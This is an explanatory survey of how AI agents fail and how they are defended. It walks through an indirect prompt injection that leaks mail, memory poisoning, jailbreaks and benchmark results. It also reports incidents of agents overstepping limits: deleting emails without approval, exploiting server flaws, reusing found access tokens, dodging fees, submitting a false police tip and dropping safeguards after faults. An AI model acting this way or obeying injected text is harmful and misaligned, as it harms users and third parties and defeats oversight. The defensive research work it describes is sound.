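# Detecting and limiting failure in AI agents: prompt injection, memory poisoning and deterministic execution

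## How an AI agent turns text into actions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls software tools and acts on what they return. A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, and in a chatbot a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent starts from a goal, works out the steps and carries them out through tools that search the web, read files, send messages or move money. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how these systems fail, includes in its working definition that people check on the agent far less often than it acts.

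A reader can usually check and correct a false statement from a chatbot. If an agent with access to a bank account makes the same error, it may send a payment that is hard to reverse, and it may repeat the error before anyone notices.

Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, some of which may be intended to steer them. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in outside material, such as a web page or an email, and an agent reads and obeys them. Many agents keep notes between sessions, so hostile content can remain in those notes after the original page or email is gone. How the agent's loop works determines where such a failure starts and where software could stop it.

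### The agent loop

The model's only information about its task is in the context, which is all the text it receives as input when it generates its next step. At the start, the context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's request and a description of each available tool. A tool is an ordinary program, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends an email. Its description gives its name, purpose and the arguments it takes.

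From this context the model writes either a reply in plain language or a tool call, which is a structured request for a program to do something. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that both are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the surrounding application tells them apart by their format. If the output is a tool call, the application can run the program, add the result to the context and send the full conversation back to the model, which writes its next reply or call. The loop normally ends when the model writes a final answer.

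*How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and any result the tool returns, but not its code. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* similarly describes the developer's code as taking "actions suggested by the model". When an agent sends an email, for example, a program outside the model reads the text the model produced and contacts a mail server.

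Costa and colleagues express the same point mathematically. They treat the model as a function M(h, T), which takes a message history h and a list of tools T and returns a tool call or a reply. A tool is a function f(d, args), which takes the current state of the stored data d and some arguments, and returns a new state d′ and a result. Only f changes d. In the simplest agent, the loop passes every tool call from M to f without checking it. The protected version first runs a policy check, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses a proposed action by fixed rules. It aborts if the call fails the check.

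For most tools, the developer's application executes the action the model proposes. But Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the model may search, read and search again several times before the developer's application receives any results. Proposing and executing are still separate steps, but a developer who wants to check every action has to know which tools run where.

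### Permissions and memory

A tool runs with someone's access rights, often the user's own. Microsoft (2025), describing how it protects its Copilot assistants, notes that indirect prompt injection relies on the application having the same access as the user. An agent with that access can open messages unrelated to its task.

Access of this kind is also a poor guide to what the user wants. Conventional software clearly defines what an account may do, but an agent gets much of its authority from instructions in ordinary language, which can be vague. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of an agent that can delete the files in its workspace but does not necessarily have permission to do so.

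An agent's short-term memory is its context, which is lost when the session ends. Its persistent memory is information that it stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents need persistent memory because the context has a maximum size. A long-running agent has to shorten its history, usually by replacing older text with a summary (a step called compaction), and has to store anything of lasting use outside the context.

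In Yang and colleagues' test setup, the memory system searches its store before each session and places what it finds in front of the user's new request, so a stored note comes back as more text in the context. After the session, the system uses a record of what happened to update the store. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents treat stored notes as trusted knowledge, and that current systems have no robust way to track where a note came from.

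### What the attacker controls

Security research begins from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. The usual threat model for agents gives the attacker limited powers. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages and the agent's whole configuration, including the model, the system message and the tool descriptions. Their attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. In their example, a search of a company database returns trusted and confidential information. A web search returns public and untrusted information and may leave a trace in a website's visitor statistics that an outsider can see.

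Dash and colleagues study attacks on memory. They assume that the attacker does not know which model the agent uses or what its memory contains, and cannot write to that memory directly or pose as the user. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the attacker adds text to one tool result in one session and does not interfere again as ordinary work continues.

These assumptions are realistic in that almost anyone can send an email or publish a web page, but they leave out some risks. A list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes compromised tools and plugins, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, so their guarantees do not cover a tool with a malicious description. Dash and colleagues exclude cases where several users share one memory store.

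### A hostile email

Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with an office task. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X's progress and send the summary to the user's manager. One email in the mailbox comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Without protection, the loop could run as follows.

1. The user's request enters the context, and the model proposes a call to the tool that reads email.
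2. The application runs the call and adds the emails to the context, the hostile one among them.
3. The model takes the attacker's sentence for an instruction and proposes a call to the tool that sends email, with the outside address as recipient.
4. The application runs that call as well, and a private message goes to the attacker.

The injection happens at the third step, where outside text becomes an instruction. The fourth step is tool misuse, because a legitimate tool does something the user never wanted. The software works as its developers built it at both steps, since the loop runs the actions the model generates and the mail tool sends mail.

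An agent with persistent memory can also store text it reads and act on it in later sessions. Yang and colleagues describe an email that misrepresents the user's preferences and asks for outgoing invoices to go to a particular address. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the request as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context. This is an example of memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that influences its later sessions.

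Injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning can follow one another in this way, but each can also occur without the others. An agent that receives an injected instruction may have no tool that could do harm. Microsoft accordingly treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. According to TechRepublic's summary, the OWASP list has separate entries for goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory, and includes ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs among the causes of tool misuse.

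Memory poisoning may leave no sign when it happens. The agent in the office example could send an accurate summary to the right manager and store a false preference in the same session. The hostile content doesn't need to contain an instruction. Dash and colleagues show that an agent can save fabricated facts because they look relevant. An ordinary injection has to be in the context every time it takes effect, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

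### Failures with no attacker

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its owner's computer, had started deleting her emails without her approval (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary of the agent's context left out her instruction. The agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to halt it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* is more cautious, stating that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete the emails.

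The explanation is Yue's own, but it fits how the loop works. Her instruction to wait for approval was a sentence in the context, and apparently no code outside the model enforced it. Once the sentence was gone, the model had no more reason to wait than if she had never written it. Costa and colleagues allow for such cases in their threat model. They write that even when all the data is trusted, a model can misread the user's intentions or make needless tool calls, with consequences much like those of an attack.

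To measure how often agents overstep, Zhang and colleagues expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates between 10.5% and 26.6% depending on the combination. They conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That forecast is too strong for everyday use, because the tasks reproduce situations in which agents are known to overstep, and the test environment deliberately leaves the forbidden action possible.

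The study compared 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version put pressure on the agent through hostile injected text and the other through an ordinary circumstance. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the hostile text and 23.5% of runs with the ordinary pressure. The study used a limited range of injections, so a determined attacker might well succeed more often. Still, a defence that detects only attacks would have missed a large share of these failures.

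Many collected incidents are also failures of this sort. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies what goes wrong between people and their agents, places 261 of 695 cases under "boundary violation", meaning that the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody records the tasks that went well.

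### Preventing, detecting and bounding

Microsoft groups its defences against injection by when they act, and the same grouping works for the other failures. Prevention is meant to stop a failure from occurring. In the office example, the application might mark the emails as outside material and tell the model not to follow instructions in them. Detection is meant to catch a failure in time. A detector is a classifier or model that assesses whether text or behaviour looks hostile, and it might flag the attacker's email before the model reads it. Bounding limits the damage when prevention and detection fail. The application might refuse to send mailbox contents to an address outside the company, whatever the model proposes.

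The defences also differ in how strong a guarantee they give. Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail. Marking outside text and classifying it are both probabilistic. The address rule is deterministic in the sense that matters for a policy check, because it always gives the same answer to the same proposed call, but it doesn't make the model that proposes the call any more predictable.

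In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI argues for limiting what an agent can do by comparing it to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so the payment system caps how much the worker can refund. OpenAI argues that screening an agent's inputs for well-made attacks amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. The company gives no figures for how often such screening fails, so this is a judgment from experience.

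Limiting the damage from an injection also has limits. Costa and colleagues describe a rule that lets information go only to people entitled to read it, but they note that the rule does not prevent injection. The hostile email could still cause the agent to send a message. It could also place a false claim about Project X in the summary, and the rule would allow this because the manager is a permitted reader. Asking the user to confirm each risky action can also limit the damage, but people tire of confirming, and an attacker may persuade them to approve one.

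A bound, however, does not depend on knowing why the model proposed an action. Code that blocked any email deletion without a recorded approval would have stopped Yue's agent too, whether or not her instruction had survived compaction.

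## Prompt injection and why models fall for it

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model makes it deviate from the instructions it should follow. In the office example, this happened when the model treated a sentence in an attacker's email as if the user had written it.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by who supplies the hostile text. In direct prompt injection, the user types it, as when a customer tries to talk a shop's chatbot out of the shop's refund rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts it in material the agent retrieves, and the user is usually the victim.

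A jailbreak is a direct prompt injection that tries to get past a model's safety training, such as its refusal to help with weapons. That training gives little protection against indirect injection, because the attacker may not need anything the model would refuse. For example, forwarding an email is an ordinary task that does harm here only because an attacker requested it. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, since they look legitimate to it.

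### One sequence of tokens

The context reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, a paper on training agents to resist injection, write the context as

c = ρ(σ, T, u, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ)

Here σ is the system message, T is the list of tools and u is the user's request. Each a is an action the agent took, and each o is its result. The function ρ is the chat template, a fixed format that joins the pieces. An attacker who controls part of a result o inserts a string into it and leaves the rest of c unchanged. The model then generates its next action from the whole of c, one token at a time.

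The chat template marks where each piece of the input begins and ends, so a tool result normally looks different from a user's message. The model receives those marks as more tokens, though, and learns in training how much weight to give an instruction in each position. No rule in the software makes it obey the user over an email. An operating system, by contrast, checks a program's permissions in code before letting it open a protected file.

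The effect of spotlighting, the defence of marking outside text, depends heavily on the model. Dhouib and colleagues tested it on three models whose weights anyone can download, using attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test described below. The attack success rate, here the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal was met, fell from 5.8% to 0.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. It barely changed for Nemotron-3-Nano (11.7% to 11.4%) and rose from 39.5% to 43.9% for Gemma-4-12B.

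The position of an instruction also matters. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 a description of injection attacks, with examples, before the retrieved text, but this helped little. A warning after the retrieved text worked much better. They attribute the difference mainly to placement, although the later warning also told the model not to reveal private information.

More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting prompt injection. Google DeepMind has run these attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and Shi and colleagues occasionally found that a model better at following instructions was easier to attack. This makes sense if the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following.

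### From the first reports to the benchmarks

The first academic reports of direct injection appeared in 2022. Dhouib and colleagues credit them to Perez and Ribeiro, and to a separate group led by Branch that tested language models with hand-written hostile inputs. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to text that an application retrieves. According to Syed and colleagues, Greshake's group demonstrated this indirect injection against several LLM-based applications already in use.

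Two benchmarks released in 2024 let researchers compare models and defences on the same attacks. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, built from 17 tools that a user might call and 62 that an attacker might want called. In each case, the agent works on a harmless request, and something it reads, such as an email or web page, contains an injected instruction. In some cases the attacker aims to cause direct harm and succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool. In others the attacker aims to steal data and succeeds only if the agent both obtains the private information and passes it to the attacker's tool. Each case also has an "enhanced" version that reinforces the injected instruction.

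AgentDojo places an agent in one of four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a messaging platform. Each attacked run combines a user's task with a separate goal for the attacker, such as leaking information. The benchmark reports three figures:

- how often the agent finishes the user's task when there is no attack
- how often it finishes that task during an attack
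- how often the attacker's goal is met

An agent that does nothing can't be hijacked, so readers need the first two figures to interpret the third. Without any defence, Nemotron had a much lower attack success rate than Gemma on AgentDojo, but it finished only 48.5% of the ordinary tasks, against Gemma's 84.5%. Nemotron may have seemed more resistant partly because it couldn't carry out what the attacker wanted.

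In the original InjecAgent study, about one in four attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent. By 2026, only 1.0% of the basic attacks succeeded against the undefended Gemma model and none against Qwen, though 26.7% still succeeded against Nemotron. InjecAgent therefore no longer distinguishes between many models, while AgentDojo still distinguishes between some. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn (2026), uses longer tasks in which outside text may contain instructions that the agent should follow. Gemma's attack success rate there was 53.4%.

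### Training models to resist

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in retrieved text. This training appears to work very well against direct injection. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% resistance for the next model on the company's instruction-hierarchy tests. In both cases the attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI built to attack its other models.

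Google DeepMind used adversarial training, which means training on examples of attacks, for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues describe how the team built the examples:

1. They generated varied conversations in which an agent used tools and the context held private information.
2. They used automated attack methods to write injections that succeeded against the model, and inserted these into the retrieved text.
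3. They produced a correct response for each case, in which the model carries out the user's request and ignores the injection.

The team then trained the model to give the correct responses and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying an answer to copy.

In the published tests, an injection succeeded if it made the model use a tool to send private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Shi and colleagues first reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These prompts involved five tools that were absent from the training examples. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

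Shi and colleagues then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, and the improvement was smaller. The average attack success rate across the three methods and two tools fell from about 89% to 42%. The strongest method still succeeded 53.6% of the time with the email tool, which was in the training data, and 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool, which wasn't. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at the first test.

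Adding the warning after the retrieved text reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already held the older, untrained model to 10.8%, so most of the protection in that scenario came from the warning. The warning would also interfere when a user does want the agent to share private data, and Shi and colleagues suspect it works better in their simple test than it would against more complex attacks.

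### Instructions that the agent should follow

Training a model to ignore every instruction in tool results fails because the user's task often requires following some of them. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to change an account password without further help. The service emails a verification code, which the agent has to read and enter. The undefended model does this, but a model trained to resist injection stops and asks the user for the code.

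An attacker could also write an email asking for a code, so the agent can't tell from the wording alone which request is legitimate. It has to judge whether the requested step serves its assigned task. Dhouib and colleagues argue that earlier training methods discourage this judgment. These methods repeatedly penalise the model for following directions in tool results and seldom reward it for following useful ones, so the model learns to treat tool results as information and avoids acting on them.

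Seven harmless tasks given to Gemma illustrate this. In one, a course website requires the agent to publish the syllabus before it can open enrolment. A version of Gemma trained on fixed model answers left all seven tasks unfinished, and a version trained with SecAlign++, an earlier defence, left four unfinished. SecAlign++ gives untrusted text its own role in the chat template and teaches the model to prefer answers to the real request over answers to the injected one. The seven tasks don't show how often such failures occur in practice.

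Shi and colleagues, however, report that adversarial training need not noticeably harm a model's other abilities. Their evidence of general ability is Gemini 2.5's position on a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. The two findings are compatible, because such a leaderboard would not reveal an agent that stops halfway through a password change.

RAISED, published in October 2026, tries to keep the useful behaviour by using the original model as its own teacher. A frozen copy of the model generates small simulated tasks, with working tools and a program that checks the outcome. The researchers steer it towards tasks in which a tool result contains an instruction the agent needs. The frozen copy solves each task. Then, in a separate call that leaves out the user's request, it writes injections for some of the tool results.

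A second copy, the student, then learns to make the predictions that the frozen copy made when there was no injection. Training minimises

Σᵢ D_KL(qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | h′ᵢ))

where qᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution for token i after the clean history, and p_θ is the student's distribution. The student's history h′ᵢ is sometimes the clean one and sometimes the same one with an injection added. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. Legitimate instructions appear in both versions of the history, so the student keeps following them. Only the injection differs, and the student learns to act as if it were absent.

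The results for Gemma on the two harder benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark and defence | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| AgentDojo, SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo, RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn, no defence | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| AgentDyn, SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
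| AgentDyn, RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

RAISED also reduced AgentDojo's attack success rate from 11.7% to 0.5% for Nemotron and from 5.8% to 0.9% for Qwen.

The table somewhat overstates RAISED's advantage, because Dhouib and colleagues trained SecAlign++ on its usual examples, which contain no tool calls. When they used SecAlign++'s training objective with the same self-generated tasks as RAISED, the resulting model completed 82.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and 55.6% of AgentDyn's, with equally low attack success rates. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on tasks where the agent has to follow a tool's instructions. When the researchers stopped steering the frozen copy towards such tasks, RAISED's scores fell to 80.8% and 56.7%.

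The method can't correct the original model's mistakes. If the frozen copy would choose the wrong tool on a clean page, the student learns to choose it too.

### Results for 2026 models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for prompt injection improved quickly during 2026. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79%. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and also used GPT-Red for these tests, so the figures mostly measure resistance to a familiar kind of attacker.

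Gray Swan, an outside AI security testing company, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public competitions, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, with safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's models have also done well on a Gray Swan benchmark. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far. Opus 5 overtook it in July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, with an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5. These figures may not be directly comparable with OpenAI's, since the companies may have used different attacks and safeguards.

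The Decoder's headline refers to another result, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%.

Results also depend heavily on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer ones have since overtaken. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

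These percentages don't measure the probability of a breach in ordinary use, as TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's figures. Most emails contain no attack, and deployed products have protections beyond the model. But an attacker can send one message to many people and needs only a few of their agents to follow it. Shi and colleagues found that developing a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

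Training makes attacks fail more often and makes them harder to develop, but it gives no guarantee. Developers can't list every possible attack, and a model that resists the attacks they tried may still fall for others. Mathematical proofs of worst-case behaviour exist only for small models in toy settings, according to Shi and colleagues. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

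Dhouib and colleagues are similarly careful about RAISED. Their tests used only fixed attacks, not tailored to the model under attack. They also tried a program that adapts its attacks to a particular model, but for most combinations of model and defence it never found a successful attack to learn from. They do not count this as evidence of robustness, and they recommend using RAISED alongside access controls and limits on tools.

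## Tool misuse and other wrong actions

A model's mistaken judgement has no effect outside the conversation until a program acts on it. In the office example, the mail server received a valid request from an authorised account, without any information about why the model had proposed it.

Other mistakes also do harm through the agent's actions, whatever caused them. In a survey of agent failures, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure begins when a system treats the model's output as ready to run. They want enough separation between planning and acting for something to check, delay or block a bad decision before it has side effects. An email saved as a draft, for example, can still be stopped before it is sent. They also cite research in which models that had learned to refuse harmful requests in chat remained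 vulnerable when they operated a browser, so safe behaviour in conversation may not carry over to actions.

### Four forms of tool misuse

Jing and colleagues distinguish four ways an agent can misuse tools. It can choose the wrong tool, pass unsafe arguments, trust a hostile result, or combine reasonable-looking calls into a harmful sequence.

An agent can choose the wrong tool, for example by calling one that deletes old messages when the user asked it to archive them. The model picks a tool by reading the descriptions in its context, so it can easily confuse tools with similar descriptions. Attackers can also exploit this reliance on descriptions. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format in which outside services describe what they offer. The model often reads these descriptions before it calls any tool, and Jing and colleagues point out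 that the wording can influence which tool the model prefers.

An agent can also choose the right tool but give it the wrong arguments. If asked to delete a temporary folder, it might call the correct deletion tool but name the parent folder, which holds the user's whole project. A tool that checks only the format of its arguments will accept this, because the parent folder's name is also valid. The same kind of check would accept the attacker's address in the office example, which was a valid email address.

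An agent that trusts a hostile tool result may follow instructions injected into it, but it may also act on false information. For example, if an attacker has altered the page where an agent looks up a supplier's bank details, the agent may pay the attacker while following only the user's instructions. Training the model to ignore instructions in tool results wouldn't prevent that payment.

Some harm comes only from a combination of calls. An agent may have permission to read a company's salary file and to post in a public channel, but posting a summary of the file would still be a serious leak. The order of calls can also matter. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to preserve a file's original contents before changing it. If the agent edits the file before copying it, it makes the same two calls as it would in the correct order, but the backup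 contains only the edited version. Each call may look harmless on its own, so Jing and colleagues argue that a safety assessment has to cover the full series of calls, arguments and results.

These forms often occur together. In the office example, the model trusted a hostile email and then passed an unsafe argument. Separating them is still useful because catching each one takes different information. Catching a deletion where the user asked for archiving requires only the name of the tool. Catching the payment to the wrong account requires knowing where the bank details came from, and catching the salary leak requires a record of what the agent read earlier.

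### How permissions set the size of the damage

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage an error can do, though it doesn't make the model less likely to err. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear out" last year's invoices, meaning that it should archive them, and the agent takes this as a request to delete them. An agent with read-only access can't delete anything, and one with full rights over a single folder can delete only that folder's contents. An agent with administrator rights could delete the whole company's records.

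Security engineers try to give each program only the access its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. Jing and colleagues include it among the defences for agents. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because the developer of a general assistant doesn't know in advance what users will ask for and may grant broad access to cover most requests.

Tools that run code are especially difficult to limit because the argument to such a tool is a program, which can do whatever the account running it can do unless something else confines it. Jing and colleagues cite two benchmarks, CIBER and MOSAIC-Bench, as evidence that tool misuse leads to direct harm much more easily once an agent can run code or handle complex coding work.

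An agent may also have more access than its developer intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. An estimate of the possible damage based on the intended permissions would have been far too low.

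### The lethal trifecta

An agent is particularly vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Such an agent can read an attacker's instructions in the untrusted content, collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

The agent in the office example had the full set. It could read the user's mailbox, the mailbox contained a stranger's email, and the agent could send messages to any address. Taking away any one of these would have stopped the theft:

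- Without private data, the agent would have had nothing worth stealing.
- Without untrusted content, the attacker would have had no way to give the agent instructions.
- Without a way to send data out, the agent could have followed the instructions and still failed to deliver the message.

Each part is an ordinary feature. An assistant that searches a company's files needs private data, and one that researches a topic online needs untrusted content. Approving tools one at a time is therefore unsafe. A user who connects a web browser to an assistant that already reads private files may complete the trifecta without granting any permission that looks risky.

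A single tool can also supply two of the trifecta's three parts. Willison explains that the ordinary Claude chat product has private data in its memories of earlier conversations, and that its tool for opening web pages can both bring in hostile instructions and send data out. The tool can send data out because the server sees each address it requests, and an address can contain information. To prevent this, Anthropic let the tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that its companion search tool had returned. Willison had been impressed by this design, but in July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it. Removing the third part, the ability to send data out, therefore takes more than removing an agent's email tool.

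The trifecta describes data theft by an outsider, and many other failures don't need all three parts. An agent that can't send data out can still delete files. Even with no untrusted content in its context, an agent can leak a document by emailing it to the wrong recipient.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Agents also take wrong actions when nobody is attacking them. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary circumstances led agents to exceed their authority more often than hostile text did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from real websites and servers. The report, published on October 9, groups them into four categories:

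- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool that fetches web pages

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises several cases of wrong actions by Claude models. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, it exploited a flaw in the university's server. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens (which a server accepts as proof of authorisation) in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. During a researcher's statistics project, the same model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a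 database without paying the agency's fee. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The tokens also show a weakness in relying on the permissions a developer grants. Nobody had given Mythos 5 those tokens, but it found them and the servers accepted them.

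In the best-known case, which involved no obstacle, Claude Haiku 4.5 was tasked with "generating and performing example tasks on randomly ...". Its instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but did not ban submitting forms in general. On July 18, 2026, it came to a page on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, though the website gave no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

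Claude used the right tool but passed it a harmful argument. The form was open to the public, so tighter access rights wouldn't have prevented the submission, but a ban on submitting forms would have. Anthropic says Claude appears to have been producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though this view may change with further analysis. Claude's reason made little difference to the police, since the tip presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a killing.

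Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. The tip did little harm only because the website screened it out.

Anthropic took much longer to notice. According to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny, the company discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it on October 7, although Anthropic put the date at October 8 in its own note, and they called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

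Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models had done. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that this review began in July with cybersecurity tests and only later covered other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Such reviews are difficult because there are so many transcripts. For its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to examine the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed an incident from January.

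In response to the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It started changing its training too, but acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough. When Anthropic tested its new tooling, it blocked every case in the report. That is a useful minimum, but Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the test doesn't show how well the tooling would catch new kinds of wrong action.

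*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department processed. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the incidents as minimal. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved, and officials then said that AI companies must notify those affected by such incidents.

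Readers can't use the report to estimate how often Claude behaves this way. Rijo notes that Anthropic investigated its own products and did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### Losing a safeguard while recovering from an error

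Persistence is often useful because tools fail frequently, and an agent that stopped at every error would finish little. But a persistent agent may find another way to finish the task that leaves out a safeguard. Ma and colleagues studied this problem in controlled experiments.

Researchers built a test environment with working tools and twelve kinds of task, covering file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task required the agent to take a precaution, such as saving the original file before editing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or confirming its access rights before running a query. The tools did not enforce these precautions, so an agent could skip them and carry on.

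Ma and colleagues ran seven models on every task under three conditions, for 756 runs in total. In the first condition all the tools worked, in the second faults occurred at random, and in the third the protective step itself failed temporarily. The researchers judged each run by the resulting files, uploads and queries, not by the agent's own account. They counted every run in which a sensitive action took place without its protection, and separately counted those in which the agent dropped the protection after a fault.

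| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection missing | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools working | 251 | 33.5% | not applicable |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults in the protective step | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

The agents skipped a required protection in a third of runs even when there were no faults. Faults in the protective step raised this to about half. Random faults had a smaller effect, partly because agents encountered them less often.

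Agents finished the requested task in 39 of the 50 runs in which they dropped a protection after a fault, so a user who checked only whether the report had reached its destination would have seen a success. After a fault in the protective step, agents dropped the protection most often in database queries (22.2% of runs), followed by uploads (17.9%) and file changes (9.5%).

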